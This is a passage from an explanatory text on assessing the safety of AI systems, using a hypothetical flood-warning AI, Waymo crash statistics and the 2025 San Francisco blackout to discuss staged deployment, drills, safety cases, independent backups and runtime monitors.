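One successful landing is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable, because on its own it gives an upper confidence bound of 95% on the probability of failure. According to King Air Magazine, Blackhawk Aerospace, which had installed Autoland in that aircraft ten months earlier, said the landing moved the technology from theoretical to proven, a much stronger claim than one success supports.

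Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that Autoland works in 99% of emergencies or in 80%. After one success, the probability of the 99% figure rises from 50% to only 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80), or 55%. One failure would have lowered it to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. Like the earthquake alarm's three correct warnings, one success is weak evidence that a system is good rather than mediocre, so most of the justified trust in Autoland has to come from testing before it entered service.

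The landing showed that the automatic trigger and the whole sequence could work on an aircraft in everyday service. To count it towards a success rate, an assessor also needs to know about emergencies in which Autoland should have engaged but did not. Such an event might never have reached the news if the pilots landed safely themselves.

The flight is even weaker evidence about how pilots will use the system. The pilots left a correctly working system alone, which doesn't show whether they would have taken over from a faulty one, even though the operator praised their "exceptional judgment" (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). To test that, testers have to give people a system that makes mistakes.

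### Drills for the valley's officers

ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report of a 2021 workshop on military testing, recommends evaluating the person and the machine as one system, in conditions that match real use. For the valley, testers could disconnect the siren and send recorded or simulated floods to the officer's normal screen without notice. Some drills should contain a correct alarm, some a false alarm, and some a flood that the model misses.

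*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests a useful way to record the results. The tester notes the person's first decision, the AI's output and the person's final decision, then counts changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Suppose that drills across many valleys give these results:

| What the model does | Officers right before seeing its output | Officers right afterwards |
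|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct alarm | 80% | 97% |
| Gives a false alarm | 90% | 60% |
| Misses a flood | 80% | 50% |

Officers accept 97% of correct alarms and 40% of false ones, so they do rely on the model less when it is wrong. But wrong outputs still mislead officers, who do worse after seeing one than before.

The tester can then calculate how well officer and model perform together:

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.50 ≈ 96.5% of floods warned

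The model alone would have warned of 99% of floods. The officers catch half of the floods it misses, but it misses so few that they lose far more warnings by dismissing true alarms. They also stop 60% of its false alarms, or about 2.2 in ten years, which works out to about 89 fewer false alarms for each extra unwarned flood. The council's threshold makes sense only if an unwarned flood is at least 90 times as bad as a false alarm, so on these figures the council should not let officers cancel alarms. If officers could only add alarms, the town would get a warning in 99.5% of floods, though officers might raise some false alarms of their own.

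Asking for a first decision may make officers think harder than they would in a real emergency. Testers should run some drills without that step and check whether the final decisions get worse. In drills that keep the step, they can compare first decisions from year to year. A fall from 80% to 70% correct would suggest that officers were losing the skill to work without the model.

The number of drills limits what they can establish. To show with 95% confidence that officers dismiss no more than one true alarm in 100, a supplier needs 299 drills with no dismissals. A supplier with 299 valleys could run one drill in each within a month, but the result would describe its officers on average. An officer drilled once a month would need more than eight years to reach 100 events, the number that gave a fairly reliable score for an airport screener.

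### The costs of drills

Drills can teach officers to accept false alarms or to dismiss real ones. If officers had a drill flood every month, and the model correctly raised an alarm each time, about 97% of the alarms they saw would warrant the siren. They would learn to accept every alarm, as the Patriot crews did. Including false alarms in the drills avoids this, but officers who see many of them may become too ready to dismiss a real one. Testers therefore have to check for both errors after changing the mix of real and false alarms. They should also vary the cause of the flood, because practice with heavy rain may not help officers recognise an ice jam.

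Officers may recognise a drill, especially if it simulates a flood in dry weather. Drills are more believable in wet weather, but real floods are also more likely then, and an officer who mistakes one for a drill may respond too slowly. The officers should treat every alarm as real, and testers should cancel drills whenever the river is already high. When radiologists tried to report an abnormality in a test case, Evans and colleagues told them it was a test and blocked the case from the official records. They did not reveal the other test cases, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The valley's software could similarly reveal a drill only after the officer orders the siren, and then show the live gauge readings.

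Testing residents by sounding the siren would do much more harm. If they could not tell a monthly test from a real warning, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 21% to less than 1%, and many people would probably stop responding (alarm fatigue). Announced drills can measure how long it takes to evacuate the town, but not whether people will leave when they are unsure the danger is real.

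The system's false alarms can show how residents would respond to a real warning, at no extra cost, because residents don't know that the alarms are false until afterwards. At the permitted rate, 299 valleys would have about 109 false alarms a year. After each one, the council could record how many people left within two hours. If far fewer leave at a town's third false alarm than at its first, the council's limit on false alarms is too high, even if the model meets it.

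## Introducing the system in stages and reading its record

Tests based on past floods, simulations and drills can all leave something out, so the council eventually has to use the system in real floods. In *staged deployment*, the supplier expands the system's use or authority one step at a time, and only if the evidence from the previous step supports it. This limits the harm if the system turns out worse than expected.

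### Five stages

| Stage | Evidence it gives | What it leaves unknown | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the system runs on live data and nobody acts on its output | Missed floods, late alarms and false alarms in real conditions | How officers and residents react to a warning | It misses a flood or exceeds the limit on false alarms |
| Advice: a duty officer sees the alarm and decides | How officers use good and bad advice | How the system would do without them | Officers follow bad advice or dismiss good advice more often than in drills |
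| Supervised action: the siren sounds unless an officer cancels it | Whether the model, siren and power supply work together | What would have happened if nobody had stepped in | An officer has to prevent a serious error, or fails to notice one |
| Action alone in limited conditions, such as valleys with slow rivers and new gauges | Results of the whole system in those valleys | Results in steep valleys or during ice jams | It misses a flood, or conditions go beyond the limits |
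| Wider use | Unusual conditions, and failures that affect many valleys | Events that have still not happened | Several valleys fail together, or a new kind of failure appears |

If the supplier runs the system in *shadow mode* in 300 valleys for a year, it can expect about 30 floods and nearly 110,000 days without one. At the permitted rate, the system would raise about 110 false alarms, enough to measure its false-alarm rate to within about 20%. But even if it missed none of the 30 floods, its miss probability could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, almost ten times the council's limit.

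Shadow mode suits flood warnings because the river rises the same way whether or not the siren sounds. It suits driving less well. If the software would have braked when the human driver did not, the recording doesn't show what the car behind would have done, so engineers have to simulate it.

The supplier and the council should agree on the rules for stopping before each stage begins, because a supplier that has already invested in a rollout will be tempted to explain failures away. The rules also have to allow for bad luck. A system that misses exactly 1% of floods has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 30, but less than a 4% chance of missing two or more. One miss could therefore send the system back a stage while engineers look for the cause, and a second could end the trial. But the council allows the system to direct residents into floodwater in only one flood in 1,000, so a single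 case in the first 30 floods should stop the system in every valley.

Returning to an earlier stage is possible only if the older method is still available. If the town has dismissed its warden, switching off the AI leaves it with no warnings.

### How past safe operation can justify the next step

Thirty floods can't show that the system meets the council's limit, but they can support a smaller claim, such as that the system will probably get through the next few floods without failing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using such claims to manage a rollout, with each successful step adding evidence that justifies a larger one. The method sets a cautious lower limit on the chance of operating without failure over a fixed future period, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical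 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the "confidence horizon".

The valley's figures can illustrate this. Suppose the supplier will accept at most a 5% chance of any unwarned flood during the next step. The assessor is 50% sure, before any floods, that the system cannot fail on floods of the kind in the claim. As in the earlier conservative calculation, the other 50% goes to whichever failure probability, q, gives the worst result. After n successes, the chance of at least one failure in the next m floods is

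[(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [1 + (1 − q)ⁿ]

With 30 successes and six floods to come, this is largest when q is about 4%, and it then equals 4.9%. The supplier can therefore go live for about six floods. The answer depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Belief, before any floods, that the system cannot fail | Further floods allowed after 30 successes |
|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 1 |
| 50% | 6 |
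| 90% | 90 |

With the 50% belief, the supplier could go live in 60 valleys in the second year, since those valleys would have about six floods in total. The other 240 would stay in shadow mode. If all went well, the system would have handled about 60 floods by the end of that year, which would justify going live in 120 valleys, with about 12 floods, in the third. At this pace, all 300 valleys would be live in the sixth year. If the supplier had switched on all 300 in the second year, the worst-case chance of an unwarned flood would have been 17%.

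The 5% limit applies to each step separately, so the risk over the whole rollout can be higher. The council's claim would also remain unproven for years. When the last valleys went live, after about 150 floods, the upper confidence bound on the failure probability would still be 2%, twice the 1% limit.

Bootstrapping can't justify the first step, because with no record, a 50% belief allows up to a 50% chance that the system fails as soon as people depend on it. Running the system in shadow mode for the first 30 floods avoids this by building a record without putting anyone at risk, but the 50% belief still needs support from earlier evidence. A failure would eliminate that belief and the case for the next step, so the supplier would have a clear reason to stop.

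### Waymo's stages and crash record

Waymo introduces its driverless taxis in similar stages. In July 2026, it was testing a new vehicle with a specialist on board and preparing to carry its own employees in four more cities with nobody at the wheel. In Houston, it began carrying invited riders in February and had carried more than 100,000 of them before it opened the service to everyone in August.

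By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo's safety page gives the rates for the first 220.6 million of those miles, up to March 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
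|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |

The figures in the first row correspond to three Waymo crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. Chance can't account for the difference, even though three is a small number, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the average number of crashes for such a fleet is about eight.

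Waymo built the human benchmark for this comparison from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Busy districts have more crashes, so it weighted each area by how much Waymo's cars drive there. For crashes with any injury, it also raised the human rate, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the 82% reduction would be about 73%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

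Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo still could not match the time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages. Waymo also combines all versions of its software, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The result is therefore an average over many versions and is weaker evidence about the one now on the road. Over a third of the 270 million miles date from the first half of 2026, since the total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million.

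The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report even slight contacts, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the reports on all companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They excluded 78% as too minor. The rest included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

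Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

San Francisco also shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 7.25 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, probably in large part because they averaged over the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes. They also counted fewer of Waymo's own injury crashes, because they judged some complaints of pain too minor for a police report. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% on Waymo's figures and 76% on theirs. Waymo's cars do better either way, but an assessor shouldn't rely much on the exact percentage.

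Empty cars lower the injury figures without any improvement in driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of a set of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, although empty cars may still affect the size of the injury reduction.

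The independent studies also depend on the companies for data. Waymo supplies its own mileage, and operators write the crash reports. Jang gave a language model the reports of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Its output matched the contact data in only seven cases, apparently because it adopted the operators' way of describing events. People who read the same reports, as the IIHS researchers did, could make the same mistake.

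Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Their results apply only to Waymo's cars in the places and years they studied.

Waymo's safety page gives no separate comparison for deaths because the company has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its September 2026 announcement of the 270 million miles gives none either. In the IIHS data, human drivers on similar roads were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have been in about five over Waymo's 220.6 million. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of its crashes can have been fatal, not counting any for which it had not obtained a police report. The difference between three and five could easily be due to chance. An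 assessor could be 95% confident that Waymo's fatal crash rate was lower only if Waymo had been in no more than one fatal crash.

RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanged software, so it is not a threshold that Waymo is about to cross.

### The San Francisco blackout

A crash rate leaves out other kinds of harm. It counts a stopped Waymo that another driver hits, but not one that delays an ambulance.

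On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote human helper that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for a reply blocked the streets.

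The delays also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the city fleet at about 1,000, so KQED's figure may count some cars more than once. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and first responders had to move two. Waymo later told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

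Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says the rule had worked in smaller outages. An invented example shows how such a rule can work for a small fleet and fail for a large one. Suppose there are 50 helpers, and each takes a minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every five hours, so 1,000 cars produce only three or four requests a minute. In a blackout, each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving.

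| Cars in the blackout | Cars moving at any time | Average wait before a helper is free |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | Almost none |
| 300 | 250 | Almost none if requests are evenly spaced |
| 1,000 | 250 | 14 minutes |

The helpers can answer at most 50 requests a minute, enough to keep 250 cars moving. Once the fleet passes 300, every extra car adds to the number standing still. Neither trials with 100 cars nor millions of ordinary miles with 1,000 cars would have revealed any fault in the rule.

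Per-mile records provide little evidence about events like this because many cars face the same problem at once. The 7,000 signals belong to one blackout, so they are not 7,000 independent trials. Similarly, 30 valleys flooded by one storm may amount to a single trial. To judge how a fleet copes with blackouts, an assessor should count blackouts and note the size of each relative to the fleet.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, disputed that the event was unusual, since California often loses power. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed that some stalled Waymos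 were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. San Francisco's mayor says he phoned the company's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the streets. With a rule agreed in advance, Waymo could have acted sooner, for example by stopping new trips whenever the average wait for a helper passed one minute. The company would also need a way to park its cars without help, because cars left in the road make the jam worse.

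Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts and says it has improved staffing for large incidents, but at a hearing in March 2026 it could not say how many people it had added. It employed 70 remote helpers for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Since July 2026, California law has required driverless car companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Koopman has proposed that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites with city officials, which would allow people to check these changes before the next large blackout.

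### Two other halts

The Cruise accident of October 2023 was a different kind of failure because it involved a single car, which dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped all driverless operation that month. Teoh and colleagues think that this accident and one in 2018, in which an Uber development car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

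A single accident can justify halting a fleet, even though it is poor evidence of how often such accidents happen. Cruise's accident showed that the car may keep moving with a person underneath it, and every car with the same software may do the same. The company's average crash rate could not have settled whether its cars should keep operating. Cruise did not publish enough mileage for IIHS to calculate one, and even a good rate would have been weak evidence of how the car behaves after a collision.

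OpenAI found failures earlier, before outside customers had the system. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that works on long tasks without supervision. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and the company suspended access. It then built new tests from those failures, trained the model further, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

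OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model. The episode supports that conclusion, and staff use exposed fewer people than a public release would have. It is weaker evidence that the repaired model is safe, because the engineers knew which failures they were trying to remove and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. Google's engineers also knew the failures they were fixing when they simulated the Turkish earthquake again. An outside assessor would want to see the model's results on tasks that weren't used in the repairs, and how many hours it has since been used without a serious failure.

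### When early deployment is worth the risk

Waiting to introduce driverless cars also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Waymo cites simulations by RAND in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

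RAND assumes in its comparison that the cars are safer than human drivers, but nobody knows this before the first stage. Suppose a new car is equally likely to be twice as safe as human drivers or five times as dangerous. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.23 serious crashes per million miles. Over a first stage of 10 million miles, the safer car would average 1.15 serious crashes and the dangerous one 11.5. If the company stops at the fifth serious crash, it has a 99% chance of stopping the dangerous car, after about four million miles on average, and less than a 1% chance of stopping the safer one.

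Human drivers would have had about one serious crash over four million miles, so the dangerous car would cause about four extra before being caught. If the car is the safer one, it will prevent about 115 serious crashes over its next billion miles. The dangerous car would cause about 920 extra serious crashes if a company drove it for a billion miles. On these figures, a limited trial and the rule for stopping it are both clearly worthwhile.

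The argument for a staged rollout depends on small failures appearing early enough to stop the rollout before a large one. A missed flood can kill many people at once, so the valley's supplier should learn as much as it can in shadow mode before anyone relies on the alarm. A problem like the blackout is even harder to catch early because it may not appear until the fleet is large, so drills and simulations at the planned size have to come before the expansion.

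The burden of proof is also disputed. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said in 2025 that the company's case for "iterative deployment", meaning releasing models and learning from their use, favoured release too heavily. As he read it, OpenAI would hold a model back only if there were incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under staged deployment, the developer instead needs supporting evidence before taking each step.

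The people at risk often did not choose to take part. Pedestrians have to share the road with driverless cars, and Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the cars' development. A company that gains from expansion should therefore not be the only judge of when to stop. Regulators can set limits for each stage in advance, but they need figures from operators to enforce them. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. Only Waymo currently comes close to doing this.

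## Combining the evidence and adding independent backups

After a year in shadow mode, the valley's supplier has replays of 12 past floods, simulated ice jams, drills with duty officers and a record of about 30 real floods across 300 valleys. None of these alone supports the council's claim. The supplier can combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, put this step at the end of the engineering process, when someone must decide whether to allow the system into service.

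### A safety case for the valley

The top claim is the council's own claim that residents get two hours' warning in 99 of every 100 floods within the agreed limits. The supplier divides this into sub-claims that would together make it true, and records the evidence for each sub-claim and the main reason to doubt it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The council has listed every serious way to fail | Hazard analysis, records of past floods | The people who made the list have seen few floods |
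| The model detects ordinary floods in time | 12 replays, 30 floods in shadow mode without a miss | The shadow-mode record is compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5% |
| The model copes with ice jams and broken gauges | Simulated ice jams, replays with gauges switched off | Real ice may behave differently from simulated ice |
| The siren sounds when the model raises an alarm | Drills, siren tests | A storm may cut off the siren's power |
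| The evidence still applies to the system in use | Records of software updates and changes to the river | The supplier wants to retrain the model every year |

The argument is weakest at the second sub-claim, and the other rows make the problem worse by using up part of the council's 1% allowance. Suppose ice jams cause one flood in 200 and the model misses them all, and the siren fails in one flood in 1,000. That leaves 0.4% for the model's misses in ordinary floods, and the supplier would need about 750 floods without a miss to support that figure.

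Confidence also falls when claims are combined. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims may be only 75% confident that all five are true. To be 95% confident in all five, however they are related, the assessor needs 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of floods needed from 750 to about 1,150. No number of floods can give a percentage confidence in the first sub-claim, because whether a list is complete is a matter of judgement.

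Meeting the 1% limit may not be enough. Kläs and colleagues want a separate argument that the developer has removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. For example, the supplier should install a cheap extra gauge that would halve the missed floods, even if the system already meets the limit.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) explains why a measured failure rate is seldom enough for a safety case. Nobody can fully describe the mix of situations a complex system will meet, and a trained model's failures cluster in some of them, so the measured rate only approximates the rate in use. He therefore adds evidence about the model's particular weaknesses and about how well other parts of the system catch its errors. He expects that many uses will lack a convincing safety argument until people require less of the model, for example by using it in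 fewer situations.

### Requiring less of the AI

The supplier can install a second, simpler alarm beside the AI. Suppose this device sounds the siren whenever the water at one upstream gauge passes a fixed mark, and that it misses 5% of floods. The town then goes unwarned only when both the AI and the device miss a flood.

For the AI, the supplier assumes a miss rate of 9.5%, the upper confidence bound from shadow mode. If the two alarms fail independently, they both miss

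0.095 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5% of floods

which is half the council's limit. The calculation allows a much weaker AI than before. With an independent backup that misses 5%, the AI could miss up to 20% of floods, and 14 floods without a miss would be enough to support that figure. Without the backup, the supplier would need 299.

The saving depends on the AI and the gauge failing independently. A flood that is hard for the AI to detect may also be hard for the gauge to detect, so the supplier needs to know how often the gauge misses the floods that the AI misses.

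| Share of the AI's missed floods that the gauge also misses | Floods that both miss |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.5% |
| 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 53% (the AI misses every flood that the gauge misses) | 5.0% |

The gauge misses 5% of all floods in every row, so tests of the gauge alone would not distinguish between the rows. At 30%, the town goes unwarned almost three times as often as the council allows.

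Measuring this share directly is hardly easier than testing the AI alone. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 10.5%, the supplier would need to observe 27 floods that the AI missed, and the gauge would have to catch every one. An AI that misses 9.5% of floods would miss that many in about 280 floods.

The supplier can learn more by studying the gauge. Because the gauge needs no weather forecast, engineers can test it on any past flood with recorded water levels. Fifty years of records from 300 valleys would contain about 1,500 floods. The gauge would have missed roughly 75 of them, and engineers could look for what those had in common. If most began in a side stream that joins the river below the gauge, they could run the AI on those floods to see whether it misses them too.

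The second alarm also adds false alarms. If each device raised one every 1,000 days, the town would have up to seven in ten years instead of the four the council accepts, so the supplier would have to make both less sensitive. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but the town would get no warning in 14% of floods if the two are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the "dependability" perspective. Engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they know how to check. Under the alternative "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to make the AI itself reliable enough through careful training, fine-tuning and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective because engineers do not understand the inner workings of trained models well enough to rule out faults. This perspective also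 has a precedent in the methods engineers developed for using off-the-shelf software of unknown quality in critical equipment.

For some systems, the simple component doesn't exist. A device that stops a driverless car before it hits a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, and that usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both approaches. They suggest layers in which a simpler or different system checks each system that uses AI, ending with conventional equipment that engineers can verify fully.

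### When backups fail together

In a *common-cause failure*, several components or copies fail at once for the same reason. In the valley, a storm that floods the river could also cut the power to both alarms. Lightning could destroy the upstream gauge they share. If ice blocked the river below the town and caused a flood, the upstream readings would stay normal and neither alarm would sound.

A second copy of the same model would repeat its mistakes. A different model may help, but if it learned from the same archive it may have the same gaps. If several models each miss 9.5% of floods, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects every model, then all the models together will still miss at least 0.95% of floods.

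| Number of models | Floods that all miss, if independent | Floods that all miss, with a shared cause for a tenth of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.008% | 0.96% |

The shared cause sets a floor of 0.95%, however many models the supplier adds. After the third model, the supplier would do better to remove the shared cause than to add another model.

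It could do this with a gauge at the bridge, which would detect an ice-jam flood because it measures the water in the town. If the siren sounded at three metres and the river rose half a metre an hour, residents would have two hours before it reached four metres. In a valley where the river rose twice as fast, they would have one hour. The bridge gauge would also set off the siren for rises that stopped short of a flood, and these would count towards the allowed number of false alarms.

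People who act as backups can lose their independence too. In the invented drills, officers recognised 80% of the model's missed floods when they judged the readings first, but only 50% after seeing that the model had given no warning. If the model missed 9.5% of floods, the share missed by both the model and the officers would rise from 1.9% to 4.8%. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, warns that operators may stop monitoring an AI system that usually works.

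The regulators also describe how an AI system can indirectly increase the demands on a backup. Suppose an AI at a nuclear plant recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which can force the reactor to shut down too. If this tripled the demands on the reactor's protection equipment, the expected number of failures would also triple, even though the equipment was as reliable as before. A safety case that covered only the maintenance software would miss this added risk.

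One mistake can also affect many places. CNSC, ONR and NRC mention that using the same AI system at several reactor sites risks common-cause failure. Software updates create a similar risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. The valley's supplier can limit this risk by updating ten valleys first and the other 290 some weeks later. The delay would reveal a fault that stops the software from running, but probably not one that appears only in floods, since the ten valleys together average one flood a year.

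### Monitors and safe states

Besides a backup that works alongside the AI, a system can have a *runtime monitor*, which checks the AI during use and intervenes when something looks wrong. The monitor can reject readings unlike any in the training data, repeat a calculation by another method, or check that an answer is physically possible. For example, a monitor in the valley could raise a warning if the model forecast that the river would fall while every gauge was rising.

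A monitor is easiest to build when a few measurements show whether the whole system is safe. A reactor's protection equipment, for example, needs only a few readings, such as pressure, temperature and flow. Bloomfield and Rushby call the range in which a system stays safe its "viability domain". The monitor only has to detect when the system is about to leave that range, so its designers don't need to understand the AI. Engineers can also limit what the AI can do. If the surrounding equipment lets through only safe outputs, a wrong output can waste money but not cause an accident.

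Kläs and colleagues show how to include a monitor in the calculation. In their example, a missed stop sign counts as a dangerous failure only if the software also fails to mark its answer as doubtful. If a monitor in the valley flagged 80% of the floods that the AI missed, and someone always acted on the flag, the share of floods missed without a flag would fall from 9.5% to 1.9%. But if it also flagged 1% of ordinary days, someone would have to check the river by hand on about 36 days in ten years. Engineers would also need evidence for the 80% figure, which is scarce because the AI has missed few floods. They can create misses by feeding the AI faulty readings, but a monitor that catches those may not catch the AI's natural mistakes.

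Once a monitor has found a problem, the system needs a safe way to respond. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure, a train stops and the operator then takes it out of service. A driverless car can often stop too, but in the San Francisco blackout stopped cars blocked the streets. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers must ensure that enough equipment keeps working to land it.

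The flood alarm has no completely safe state. If it shuts down, residents may get no warning, and if it sounds the siren whenever its prediction is uncertain, they may stop responding. The best fallback is to hand over to the simple gauge and a warden, and to notify residents of the change.

The nuclear regulators recognise that conventional equipment sometimes can't step in quickly enough to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. In some applications, they write, those consequences may be so serious that using AI would be very challenging to justify. They contrast this with a robot that handles hazardous material inside a sealed box, where the chance that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. Adelard, a consultancy that supported two research reports for the British regulator, says the relevant factors are how easily people can detect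 a failure, how serious it is, and whether they can recover from it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several backups soon gives very small numbers. If an AI, a gauge and a warden each missed 1% of floods independently, all three would miss the same flood one time in a million. But as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a figure like this is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

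P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and in that case the risk is 1%. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 10,000

This is 100 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flawed argument. If engineers made the system ten times safer according to the same argument, the total would still be about one in 10,000.

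A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. These figures show only that careful people often make mistakes, since the papers are not safety cases and many of the errors would not have changed a conclusion.

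Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For the valley, the theory might assume that floods are independent when a single storm can cause 30 of them. The model might leave out the side stream, and the calculation might be wrong because someone entered a gauge height in feet instead of metres. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

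Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million, while it could be higher by far more.

The correction matters less for moderate risks. If the valley's case supports a 1% failure probability, but there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed and a 10% failure probability if it is, the total is 1.45%. That is a 45% increase rather than a hundredfold one, though the council should still take it seriously.

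A second argument can reduce the doubt if its flaws are independent of the first one's. In the one-in-a-million example, two such arguments would both be wrong one time in 10,000, and the total risk would fall to about two in a million. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also affected the second, the total risk would be about 11 in a million. Two analysts who use the same river model can easily make the same mistakes, just as two alarms that rely on the same faulty gauge can fail together.

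### Confirmation bias and independent review

Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The supplier usually writes the case, wants approval, and starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. Its engineers may then, without lying, describe the 12 successful replays at length and dismiss a late alarm as the result of a faulty clock.

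Suppose a supplier's team could write a convincing case for 95% of safe systems and also for 60% of unsafe ones. A council that gave the system a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to only 61% after reading a convincing case. If an independent reviewer then rejected 80% of the convincing cases for unsafe systems and 10% of those for safe ones, a case that passed review should raise the council's estimate to 88%. These figures are invented, but they show that most of a safety case's value can come from the review.

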